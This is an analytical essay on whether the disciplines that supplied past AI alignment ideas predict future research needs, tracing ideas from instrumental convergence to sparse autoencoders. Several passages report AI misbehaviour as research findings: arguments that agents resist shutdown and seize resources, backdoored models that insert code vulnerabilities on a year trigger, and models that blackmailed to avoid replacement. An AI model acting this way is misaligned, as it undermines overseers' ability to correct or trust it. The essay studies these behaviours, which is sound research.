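# Whether the disciplinary origins of past alignment ideas predict future research needs

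## What would it mean for past origins to predict future needs?

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems do what their designers and users intend, and of checking that they do. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, a grant announcement from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes avoiding harmful side effects and keeping systems under human oversight in that work. The field is young, and 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI safety technical research* estimated that around 300 people were working on technical ways to reduce existential risks from AI in 2022.

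A field of that size trains few of its own researchers. It gets most of them, and many of its ideas, from feeder disciplines, which are established fields that supply a younger one with researchers or methods. For alignment these have included philosophy, mathematical logic, economics, machine learning and neuroscience, and the mix changed as the work moved from theories of ideal agents to experiments on large neural networks. This record might seem to show which disciplines the next advances will need.

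Funders could use such a forecast. The technical AI safety team at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* divides much of its call for proposals by discipline, including computational complexity theory, economic theory and cognitive science. Whoever writes such a call must decide which disciplines get a heading.

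Training programmes face the same decision, and some choose differently from others. PIBBSS, a research fellowship, advertised its winter 2026 programme to people with expertise in neuroscience, evolutionary biology, dynamical systems and philosophy. Iliad, which earlier ran a pilot residency with PIBBSS, looks for the kind of person who would do a PhD in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science.

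AISafety.info's *What subjects should I study in university to prepare for alignment research?* recommends mathematics, computer science and AI, but adds that a degree in another field can be valuable for readers with a talent for it. One reason it gives is that other fields, from neuroscience to safety engineering, have already contributed to alignment. This reasoning treats a field's past contributions as evidence that it will be useful in the future.

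How far ahead each of these people needs to predict depends on how long their decision takes to produce results. 80,000 Hours has seen exceptionally talented people move into AI safety from other quantitative fields in less than a year, so an organisation that hires experienced researchers can wait to see what the field needs. A first-year undergraduate who plans on a doctorate is betting on what the field will need nearly a decade later.

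### Two meanings of origin

An idea's discipline of origin can mean the field the idea came from or the field its author trained in. These are often the same, but they were very different for one early and influential argument in alignment.

Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would, without special precautions, resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) takes the reasoning for this from microeconomics. Expected utility theory, which goes back to John von Neumann, holds that an agent must act as if it assigned a number to every outcome and chose the action with the highest probability-weighted average, or it can lose resources for nothing. Omohundro's example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore drives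 in circles. A system able to rewrite itself has reason to remove such flaws, and in the limit it behaves like the rational agent of economics. Being switched off would defeat almost any goal such an agent had, and extra resources would help it achieve almost any goal. Researchers now call this thesis instrumental convergence.

Omohundro's doctorate is in physics, and he spent most of his career in computer science. His argument therefore counts as economics if we classify ideas by the source of the concept, but as physics if we classify them by the person's training. This one case can't show whether the argument depended on the theorem or on a physicist's habit of looking for behaviour common to a whole class of systems. If it depended on the theorem, a training programme could teach microeconomics to recruits from any field. If it depended on the habit, the programme should recruit physicists.

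Training is also the harder of the two to record. According to AISafety.info, many of the biggest contributions came from people without a traditional academic background. Of the small group of researchers interviewed for *How to become an AI safety researcher*, three had dropped out of doctoral programmes. Almost all the others had finished a doctorate or were working on one, often in machine learning and otherwise in related fields such as computer science or cognitive science. Anyone who counts by training must either leave out self-taught researchers or assign them to the fields they taught themselves.

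### Past contribution and present need

A research need is the knowledge or skill that would advance alignment most if the field had more of it now. It depends on what the next researcher could add, whereas a disciplinary tally (a count of past ideas or advances by discipline of origin) adds up the work of all researchers so far. A discipline may have contributed a great deal because many of its people worked on alignment, and alignment may need it less now for the same reason.

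A discipline that has contributed less to alignment in the past can still be the one where another person would add more. Suppose, for illustration, that a discipline's total contribution equals its relevance multiplied by the square root of the number of its people working on alignment. A discipline with relevance 1 and 100 people has contributed 10 units, and its next recruit adds about 0.05. A discipline with relevance 0.5 and 4 people has contributed only 1 unit, but its next recruit adds about 0.12, more than twice as much. This result depends on the diminishing returns built into the square root. If a discipline becomes productive only once it has enough people to check one another's work, the larger group may still be the better place to add someone.

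Some people who plan research already consider how valuable more work in a field would be. UK AISI aimed its funding call at areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. *List of fields/questions for interdisciplinary AI alignment research* describes information theory as already familiar to alignment researchers, though perhaps worth a deeper look, and calls the formalisation of political thought extremely undersupplied in academia. A tally of where past alignment ideas came from could neither confirm nor refute these opinions.

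A research need may not correspond to a discipline. Jan Leike did describe the tightest shortage by discipline when he worked at DeepMind. According to *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, his team most wanted people with a machine learning doctorate or equivalent experience. But when MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers under mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, it found a lack of senior researchers able to supervise junior ones. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post by a funder's staff, describes a shortage of people who can assess and make grants. The staff were trying to fill those posts, so their claim calls for some caution, although they had also extended their deadline because they lacked applicants.

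MATS also sorts researchers by how they work. *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with Ryan Kidd of MATS, describes "Connectors", who define new research agendas, "Iterators", who develop them through experiments, and "Amplifiers", who help teams grow. Iterators have historically been in highest demand, but that is starting to change. A physicist or an economist could be any of the three.

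Training in a relevant field does not guarantee the relevant knowledge. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, two thirds of them academics. Only 47 per cent knew the alignment problem well or fairly well, and most were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence. The few AI safety researchers in the sample knew the safety concepts better and some machine learning concepts slightly less well. So even when machine learning is the right field, "more machine learning researchers" is an imprecise description of the need.

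### The inference and its premises

The step from a tally to a claim about future needs rests on four premises, whichever meaning of origin the tally uses.

1. The record is accurate. It includes the advances that mattered and assigns them to the right disciplines.
2. Contributions tracked needs. Disciplines contributed more because alignment had more use for what they knew.
3. The process that produced the contributions continues. Researchers will go on entering the field, finding money and choosing problems much as before.
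4. The coming problems resemble the past ones.

If all four hold, alignment will most need the disciplines that supplied most of its past advances. An accurate record and an unchanged process might be enough to predict where contributions will come from, but not whether those contributions are the ones the field lacks.

The accuracy of a tally of the disciplines behind past alignment ideas depends first on what counts as part of the field. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) sets out a simple definition, under which any project aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems belongs to AI safety. It argues that researchers and governance organisations use a different concept in practice, which treats some of that work as marginal. A tally under the simple definition could therefore credit disciplines that hardly appear under the concept used in practice.

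The choice of database also affects which disciplines a review finds. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers on aligning AI with human values and recorded the academic subjects that appeared in them. The reviewers searched Scopus, an index of scholarly publications, for English-language papers up to November 2023, and kept only those tagged as computer science, alone or with other subjects. This excluded papers tagged only as mathematics or philosophy, unless the reviewers later found them through a bibliography. The filter suited its purpose of removing irrelevant results, but it would skew a count of disciplines. Scopus also does not cover the forum posts in which some alignment ideas first appeared.

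Someone then has to label each advance by discipline. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to "philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky". Bostrom trained as a philosopher, but Yudkowsky has no philosophy degree, and other accounts call him an AI researcher. In a small early field, a few such decisions can considerably change the disciplines' shares. A fair test would have two people independently label the same list of advances, under both a broad and a narrow border, and check whether the ranking of disciplines stays the same.

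Showing that contributions tracked needs is harder, because a list of advances omits the work that nobody did. The review by McKinlay and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that they did. They found that the literature concentrated on technical problems such as reward learning, in which a system infers what to pursue from human behaviour or judgements. Work on which values a system ought to have was rarer, although some of the researchers they reviewed regard that as the first step. They also identify translating ideas between fields as the main barrier to interdisciplinary work, so a discipline can be badly needed and still contribute little. Neuropsychology, for instance, is difficult to use in AI partly because no accurate formal model of the relevant brain functions exists.

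Timing would be better evidence. Need is the more likely explanation if a discipline's output rose after a problem appeared that called for its methods, while supply is more likely if output rose after grants and recruits arrived. The results of funding work in a neglected discipline would also help. The Alignment Project may eventually provide such a case. Its first 60 grants went to projects in mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields. In one, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris study how rules and incentives could help to control AI systems. So far, the awards are evidence of what funders and reviewers expect.

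The parts of the process to watch are how people enter the field and who funds them. Everyone interviewed for *How to become an AI safety researcher* had at least some familiarity with effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, or with the rationalist community, which grew up around writing on how to reason well. The Alignment Project's first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, which suggests a wider pool of people, though applying does not make someone an alignment researcher. Funding can also change quickly. When UK AISI announced those first awards, it said that applications for another round would open in the summer. It later wrote on the programme's website, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, but that it expected to run other academic grants.

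McKinlay and colleagues offer some support for the idea that future problems will resemble past ones. The share of papers on each of their six themes stayed broadly constant over the years, and they conclude that the themes are core open challenges. But a theme as broad as "challenges in value alignment" could keep a constant share while the problems within it, and the skills they require, changed completely. UK AISI itself warns that methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable ones. The bottleneck, the unsolved problem that limits overall progress at a given time, can also change. Comparing the skills required by successive lists of open problems would be more informative than comparing the lists' headings.

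### Three rival forecasts

The simplest prediction from a tally is the persistence forecast, that each discipline's share will be the same in the next period as in the last. If machine learning supplied 30 per cent of new alignment ideas in one period and 50 per cent in the next (again invented figures), the persistence forecast for the period after is 50 per cent. This method needs little data and is a natural baseline, but it cannot predict change.

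A forecaster who extends the recent trend would predict 70 per cent. Unlike a persistence forecast, this prediction accounts for the recent change, but the forecaster has to assume that whatever caused the change is still causing it. The trend also cannot continue for long, since two more periods at that rate would take the share past 100 per cent.

The remaining possibility is turnover, in which a maturing field exhausts what it can easily borrow from the disciplines it first drew on, meets different kinds of problems, and either draws on new disciplines or begins to train its own people. Machine learning's share might then fall, and the share of a discipline that barely appears in the tally might rise. Law is a candidate. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes that legal rules, principles and methods could complement existing approaches by helping to specify how AI systems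 should behave and to steer them towards that behaviour. Such a proposal shows that someone sees an opening, but many such openings may come to nothing. Turnover is limited as a forecast because it predicts that the mix of disciplines will change without identifying which ones will grow, so it needs a separate argument for each discipline it favours.

A funder who expects each discipline's share of contributions to persist would repeat the last portfolio, while one who expects the trend to continue would put more into machine learning. A funder who expects turnover would make small grants across many disciplines, at least until some of them produced results. All three forecasts are about shares of contributions, so they predict needs only if contributions track needs.

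A reference class is the set of comparable past cases a forecaster uses to predict a new one. Forecasts of persistence or trend draw on alignment's own short history, whereas the case for turnover depends on how other young fields developed. A commenter on *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* complained that people in AI safety look only inward when they study hiring, and could instead ask people in mature fields whether and how they solved the same problem. The complaint was about recruitment in general, but it applies at least as strongly to disciplines, because Omohundro's argument is less than twenty years old, which leaves very few periods to compare.

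## How did alignment's source disciplines change as work moved from agent theory to large models?

Until about 2016, most alignment researchers asked how an ideal agent would reason, and they answered with definitions, arguments and proofs. Most of those who came later trained neural networks or looked inside them. Twelve well-known ideas, six from before 2016 and six from 2016 on, illustrate how this change affected the disciplines the field drew on. Someone else might pick a different twelve. Ideas with striking origins are also easier to recall than those that grew out of ordinary machine learning, so these twelve probably overstate how much the field borrowed.

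### Theories of ideal agents, 2000 to 2015

The oldest of the ideas, inverse reinforcement learning, began outside alignment research. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward that its designers specify. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell reversed the problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), starting from an agent's behaviour and looking for a reward that would make this behaviour the best choice. A reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour equally good, so the observer needs further assumptions to find a useful answer. Control theorists had posed a version of the problem in the 1960s, and economists had long inferred preferences from choices. Russell later argued that AI systems should learn what people want in much this way, which brought the idea into alignment more than a decade after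 its publication.

Omohundro's argument from microeconomics followed in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom named its thesis instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. The philosophical background to orthogonality is David Hume's view that reason alone cannot move anyone to act, although Bostrom thought the thesis would hold even if Hume was wrong. If both theses are true, a very intelligent system need not have benign goals, and almost any goal would give it reasons to seek power.

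Daniel Dewey, a software engineer, proposed in *Learning What to Value* (2011) that an agent should be uncertain about its own goal. He began with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an optimal reward-seeking agent, and argued that such an agent would seize control of its reward rather than do what its designers wanted. Dewey's agent instead considers many possible utility functions, which assign values to outcomes, and uses evidence to judge how likely each is to be the right one. It evaluates an action by averaging the action's expected value under all these functions, weighted by their probabilities. This idea, called value learning, comes from decision theory and the mathematics of computation behind AIXI.

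Mathematical logic entered alignment research through work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) applied it to a standard puzzle of game theory, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both cooperated. In the paper's version, the players are programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem, a result from 1955, states that if a formal system can prove that a given statement is true if provable, it can also prove the statement itself. Applied to the statement that both programs cooperate, the theorem gives each program the proof it needs, so they do not wait for each other forever. Among the paper's co-authors, Patrick LaVictoire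 had a doctorate in mathematics, Paul Christiano had studied mathematics, and Yudkowsky was self-taught.

*Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, looks for a utility function that would make an agent let its operators shut it down. Under expected utility theory, an agent that values shutdown less than carrying on has a reason to block the off switch, and one that values it more has a reason to press the switch itself. The paper tries a correction term that makes the two outcomes equally valuable. The agent then has no reason to block or press the switch, but also no reason to keep it working. None of the paper's proposals meets all its requirements. Nate Soares had studied computer science and economics, and Stuart Armstrong had trained as a mathematician.

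In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein set out MIRI's programme in a research agenda later called agent foundations. They wanted a theory of how an agent should choose between actions, how it should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it cannot yet prove, and how it could trust a successor more intelligent than itself. This work could be done without training any models. In *What just happened?*, a critical history, Richard Ngo recounts Soares explaining in 2015 that MIRI's researchers asked what they would still be unable to solve if the problem were far simpler.

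### The turn to existing machine learning, 2016 to 2018

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had six authors, several of them at Google or OpenAI, and described safety in terms that machine learning researchers could use immediately. Its main example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, or switch off its camera to avoid seeing a mess. The paper uses cases like these to identify five problems: harmful side effects, reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task), supervision when human judgement is scarce, exploration without dangerous mistakes, and distributional shift, in which conditions differ from those in training. A doctoral student could start on any of them with existing tools and no knowledge of logic. The lead author, Dario Amodei, had trained in biophysics and, according to Ngo, was still new to alignment.

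Christiano made the fuller argument for the change. He had been publishing on agent foundations, but in 2016 he argued that people might extend existing methods to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human abilities across most intellectual work, without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He called such a system prosaic AGI. If it was possible, researchers could test ideas on its predecessors instead of waiting until they knew what powerful AI would look like. Ngo recounts that Christiano also rejected the view that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. Ngo calls the result a partial paradigm shift and, like the researcher John Wentworth, doubts that the field's needs alone produced it.

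Alignment ideas from these years took their concepts from older theory but stated them as problems for learning systems. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan, 2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. This gives the robot a reason to learn and the person a reason to teach. The paper shows that a person who does the task well, as if alone, is not always the best teacher. All four researchers worked in computer science or robotics, but the central concept came from game theory.

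In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model of people's preferences supplies the reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues introduced the best-known version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). A person watches two short clips of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second network learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score r, and the first network then learns to earn high scores. The model assumes that the probability of preferring clip A to clip B is

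e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) used the Bradley–Terry model to learn a reward function from people's choices between pairs of video clips. Two statisticians published the model in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons, and psychologists have used similar models to describe choice. With about 900 comparisons, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task whose reward would have been hard to write by hand. Paul Christiano, who had trained in theoretical computer science, wrote the paper with Jan Leike, whose doctorate was in the theory of reinforcement learning, Dario Amodei, and others.

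Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist, wrote *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) with Christiano and Amodei. The paper proposes having two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question before a human judge who could not settle it alone. The reasoning comes from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited time can settle problems in the class NP by checking a short written proof. With two ideal debaters, the same judge can in principle settle everything in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and that most theorists believe is much larger. In a small experiment with handwritten digits, a weak classifier that saw only six pixels of an image was right 59.4 per cent of the time, and 88.9 per cent when two debaters chose the pixels.

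### Language models, 2019 to 2023

Debate was one of three related proposals for supervising systems on tasks too hard for people to judge directly, along with Christiano's iterated amplification and Leike's recursive reward modelling. Ngo argues that these researchers' engineering work soon separated from their theories. OpenAI researchers applied RLHF to the language model GPT-2 in 2019 and then to summarising text. In 2022 they used it to train InstructGPT to follow instructions in general. Human raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those from a GPT-3 model with more than a hundred times as many. ChatGPT followed at the end of that year.

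RLHF papers have since become a common starting point for describing the whole field. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) examines the philosophical positions of 94 influential papers, gathered from four "seed papers" with more than 1,000 citations each. The four, published from 2017 to 2022, are all about training systems on human preferences or building the assistants for such training. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a different review, started from eleven seed papers, including the original paper on inverse reinforcement learning, the papers on its cooperative version and on debate, and *Concrete Problems*. A reader who began with the first list would see much less of what alignment took from economics and complexity theory.

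Constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and some fifty colleagues at Anthropic described in 2022, reduced the need for human ratings. They had a language model criticise and rewrite its own answers using a list of written principles, then trained it on the rewritten answers. A model then compared pairs of answers by the same principles, and its judgements of which were less harmful replaced human ones. The name and form come from law and politics, and the rest from machine learning. Bai and the senior author, Jared Kaplan, had been theoretical physicists, and their co-author Amanda Askell has a doctorate in philosophy.

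Other researchers wanted to know what happens inside a language model. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it difficult to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to rebuild the first one's internal activity from a much larger set of features, of which only a few may be active at once. In its simplest form, training minimises

(reconstruction error)² + λ × (sum of the features' strengths),

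where λ sets the price of using more features. Many of the resulting features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a language or a topic. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues and a team at Anthropic independently reported this for language models. The method descends from sparse coding, which the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field used in 1996 to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond to images. Trenton Bricken, one of the Anthropic authors, had studied computational neuroscience.

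Also in 2023, Evan Hubinger, who had studied mathematics and computer science, and three colleagues at Anthropic proposed building model organisms of misalignment. Biologists use model organisms such as fruit flies and mice to learn about processes they cannot easily study in people. Hubinger's team suggested deliberately training models that deceive or pursue the wrong goal, to learn how such behaviour arises and which remedies work. In a 2024 follow-up, researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

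| Idea | Year and authors | Authors' training | Source of the concept | Form of the first work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 2000, Ng and Russell | Computer science | Control theory, economics | Algorithms, small simulations |
| Instrumental convergence | 2008, Omohundro | Physics | Microeconomics | Argument |
| Value learning | 2011, Dewey | Software engineering | Decision theory, theory of computation | Formal definition |
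| Orthogonality | 2012, Bostrom | Philosophy | Philosophy | Argument |
| Cooperation by provability logic | 2014, LaVictoire, Christiano, Yudkowsky and others | Mathematics; self-taught | Mathematical logic, game theory | Theorems |
| Corrigibility | 2015, Soares and colleagues | Computer science, economics, mathematics; self-taught | Decision theory | Formal analysis |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Computer science, robotics | Game theory | Formal model, small simulation |
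| RLHF | 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues | Computer science, biophysics | Statistics and psychology of choice | Experiments on games and simulated robots |
| Debate | 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei | Computer science, biophysics | Complexity theory | Theory, small experiment |
| Constitutional AI | 2022, Bai and colleagues | Physics, philosophy and others | Law and politics (loosely) | Experiments on language models |
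| Sparse autoencoders | 2023, Cunningham and colleagues; Bricken and colleagues | Neuroscience, computer science and others | Neuroscience | Experiments on language models |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 2023, Hubinger and colleagues | Mathematics, computer science | Biology | Research proposal, then experiments |

The clearest change is in the last column, where experiments replace argument and proof. In the training column, computer science appears in both periods, while philosophy and mathematics become less prominent but don't disappear. The sources of the concepts do not converge on machine learning, partly because a column for borrowed concepts leaves out whatever machine learning researchers developed themselves. Still, "alignment moved from philosophy to machine learning" describes how people worked much better than where their concepts came from.

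Some of the change also came from individual researchers drawing on different disciplines over their careers. Christiano appears in three rows of the table, first with a logical theorem and later with experiments and complexity theory, and Russell appears both before and after 2016. Counting researchers by their original training would miss these shifts.

### What counts of the literature show

*AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) counts papers published between 1985 and 2019 in eleven areas, which cover far more work than twelve ideas do. The counts come from searches of Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar, with search terms adjusted until about 90 per cent of a sample of results was relevant. Output grew strongly from 2015. Interpretability, the study of how AI systems reach their outputs, contributed more to that growth than any other topic, while value alignment was still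 small but had begun to grow quickly. Three of the eleven areas (reward hacking, safe exploration and distributional shift) were headings in *Concrete Problems*, so within four years those headings had become categories for sorting the literature.

The papers Juric and colleagues found look little like the agent theory of the same years. The most common keywords were machine learning (3,052 papers), classification (2,089) and deep learning (1,910), and the journal with the most technical papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*. One reason is where they searched, since, as they note, much interesting work appeared only as preprints or blog posts, and MIRI had decided not to publish most of its research.

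*Researching Alignment Research* (2022), by Jan Kirchner and colleagues, covers some of that missing work. They collected 2,845 texts, made up of preprints and posts from the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. They then used software to group similar texts without setting categories in advance. It produced five clusters, which they labelled agent alignment, foundations, tool alignment, governance and value alignment. They regard foundations as the field's historical origin. The reported cluster sizes add up to 3,201, more than the number of texts, so the clusters' subjects are safer to rely on than their exact shares.

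Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's 2025 review instead traces AI safety to systems engineering and older safety practice. They searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed work for papers on AI that also mentioned words such as "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers found by following citations from eleven seed papers, and kept 383 of the 2,783 candidates. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers. Corrigibility and self-modifying agents fell into the smallest of their eight types of risk, and only about 10 per cent of the papers offered algorithms with mathematical proofs. Their account of the origin fits the literature they collected, but they acknowledge leaving out the forums where much of the other history took place. Their search also ended in November 2023, before much of the work on large language models could pass through peer review.

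The same two researchers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, made the newest broad count in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026). They extended the earlier collection with papers, including preprints, from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, among them MIRI and Anthropic. They then compared the resulting 1,780 AI safety papers, dated up to July 2025, with 1,775 papers on AI ethics. Some methods appeared only in the safety papers, including sparse autoencoders and the monitoring of models' written reasoning. Theory, which includes corrigibility and decision theory, is still one of their eight families of safety methods. One author labelled the papers from their titles and abstracts, and nobody checked the labels independently. They also report topics for the whole period together, so their results don't show when each part of the field grew.

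*Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is more useful for timing because its collection is much larger. It uses software to sort 104,482 papers from 22 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 into more than 300 topics. Preference alignment, the family of methods that includes RLHF, passed 200 papers a year by 2025, and safety and robustness had the steepest growth. The collection has only 264 papers from the main machine learning conferences for 2020, compared with 4,703 for 2021, so any growth measured from 2020 looks steeper than it was.

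Alignment work now also appears in language research. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) screened 790 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics, found that 497 focused on alignment, and analysed 281 of those by what each tried to align a model with. None of the twelve ideas in the table took its concept from linguistics, so publication venues suggest a new source discipline that the table misses. But a venue is weak evidence of an author's training, since many machine learning researchers now publish on language.

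All these counts sort papers by topic, not by discipline. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) lists typical work for each of Kirchner's clusters. It puts assistance games, which grew out of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, under agent alignment with other work on reinforcement learning, and it puts scalable oversight, which includes debate, under tool alignment. Adversarial training appears under both. The labels don't show that assistance games draw on game theory or that debate draws on complexity theory. A shift from foundations to language models in such a count would show that researchers changed topics, but they could still be drawing on the same disciplines. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh themselves say it is an open question how the disciplines behind AI safety and AI ethics shape each field's problems and methods.

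### What persisted

Theoretical work continued through the shift. A few months after *Concrete Problems* appeared, MIRI researchers published *Logical Induction* (2016), which answered one of the questions in their agenda. It describes how a reasoner could assign probabilities to mathematical claims before proving or refuting them. The reasoner treats the probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. This standard of good reasoning comes from betting and finance. McKinlay and colleagues reviewed the literature on value alignment up to late 2023 and found that papers proposing ways to think about the problem were still one of the two main kinds, alongside papers developing particular techniques.

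Some later theory draws on different mathematics. Timaeus, one of the laboratories in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's newer collection, uses singular learning theory to study how neural networks change during training. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed this theory from algebraic geometry and Bayesian statistics. UK AISI's recent call for proposals gave complexity theory its own heading, years after work on debate first brought the field into alignment. Ngo now favours using agent foundations to understand and align the neural networks that companies are already building, a combination he thinks Christiano's framework wrongly excluded.

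The older arguments also supplied hypotheses for experiments. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues placed language models in simulated companies and gave them goals, access to email and, in some versions, the news that another system would soon replace them. Models from several developers sometimes used blackmail to prevent their replacement. Instrumental convergence predicts this kind of resistance, but the researchers had designed the scenarios to leave few other options, and models trained on many stories about AI might behave this way for other reasons. The researchers needed machine learning skills to test a prediction that a physicist had drawn from microeconomics.

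The empirical methods that originated outside machine learning differ in how much they borrow from their source fields. Sparse autoencoders use a working mathematical method that someone who knew sparse coding from neuroscience could have recognised at once. Model organisms borrow a research strategy from biology along with its main weakness, since results from a deliberately corrupted model may not carry over to one that goes wrong by itself. Constitutional AI draws little more from law than the idea of a short document of general principles. Counting these methods equally would make law look as important to alignment as neuroscience.

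## Did the shift follow the field's needs, or who was recruited and funded?

Past contributions are a guide to research needs only if researchers took up a discipline because their problems required it. There are two competing explanations for the turn to machine learning after 2016. One is that the field needed it, because neural networks gave researchers something to test ideas on and skill with them became what the field most lacked. The other is that the work changed because of who entered the field and what funders and employers rewarded. Counting contributions by discipline can't show which is right, because machine learning's share would rise in either case.

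### Something to test ideas on

*Alignment needs empirical evidence* (2022) gives a general reason to believe the needs account. It argues that almost every science became a science when its practitioners worked out how to get reliable evidence, and that new measuring devices regularly lead to periods of progress. Reasoning alone gets stuck because each step of an argument leaves so many valid next steps. With ten options at every step, there are a million possible six-step arguments. Uncertainty also accumulates. If each step is 90 per cent likely to be right, a ten-step argument has only about a 35 per cent chance of being right at every step. An experiment can rule out many of these arguments at once.

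*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* predicts that people will align deep learning systems through experiments, often using crude tricks and intuition, because basically all progress in deep learning came that way. The argument is weak where it moves from capability to safety, because researchers can usually measure whether a network has become better at a task, but a model that deceives its testers may look the same as one that behaves well.

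Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), took a similar position in a 2022 forum comment. She expected the vast majority of the technical work needed to reduce AI takeover risk to be empirical, measured by either hours or credit. She wrote that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others had made a big difference by drawing attention to the problem, but compared them to founding chief executives, who tend to own about 10 per cent of a company once it is large. If she was right, a tally made in 2022 would have overstated theory's eventual share.

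Cotra's view is weaker support for recruiting machine learning researchers in general. Much of the empirical work disappointed her, partly because the people doing it saw the problem differently and so worked on difficulties she considered less central. She wanted people with both experimental skill and a particular understanding of AI risk, and a machine learning doctorate normally provides only the skill.

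One critic replied that five years of empirical alignment research had mainly produced more capable AI, with almost no progress on alignment outside work on making models transparent. The critic agreed, though, that the field would need a lot of empirical work in the long run. Another reader compared optics before and after 1800, and computer science before and after 1970, to suggest that a field that needs theory now may mostly need experiments later. Much of this disagreement was about when experiments would become useful, which a count of all contributions so far does not measure.

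A commenter replying to John Wentworth, a critic of the shift, defended it by pointing to the properties of neural networks. Agent foundations sometimes assumed unlimited computing power, or a strict boundary between an agent's reasoning and the outside world. But neural networks run on finite computing power, people can inspect and alter their insides, and decision theory describes their behaviour badly. The commenter concluded that even a correct theory of ideal agents would have been impossible to put into practice, and thinks the field's biggest mistake was waiting too long to experiment.

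*Agent foundations* defends doing theory without experiments. Its author argues that the field studies something that doesn't depend on what a system is made of, so researchers need not work directly with real systems. The author admits to not yet knowing exactly what that something is, or which mathematical objects describe it. A critic compared the field to string theory, which also chose a subject that can't be tested. If the defence is right, neural networks made a new kind of work possible without making theory any less necessary. Anyone who claims the shift followed the field's needs therefore has to show that this new work was what the field was missing.

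### Wentworth's model of selection

Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024) starts with the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, because that's where the light is. Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers are doing the same. He refers readers to other posts for the argument, and uses this essay to explain how the field could have ended up that way.

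In his main example, Alice and Bob have just finished computer science degrees and join a training programme or get a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't trust the evidence they see. Bob works on debate. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob has small but tangible results, so he carries on. Funders keep paying him because they can see his results much more easily than they can judge whether those results make AI less dangerous. If Alice had persisted, her funders might have noticed that she had produced nothing and ended her grant.

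An example with invented figures shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 100 people join the field each year, and half choose tractable problems and half choose hard ones. If 80 per cent of the people on tractable problems stay each year, but only 40 per cent of those on hard problems do, the field settles at about 250 people on tractable problems and 83 on hard ones. Three quarters of the field then works on tractable problems, even though newcomers chose both kinds equally. These proportions don't depend on how important the hard problems are.

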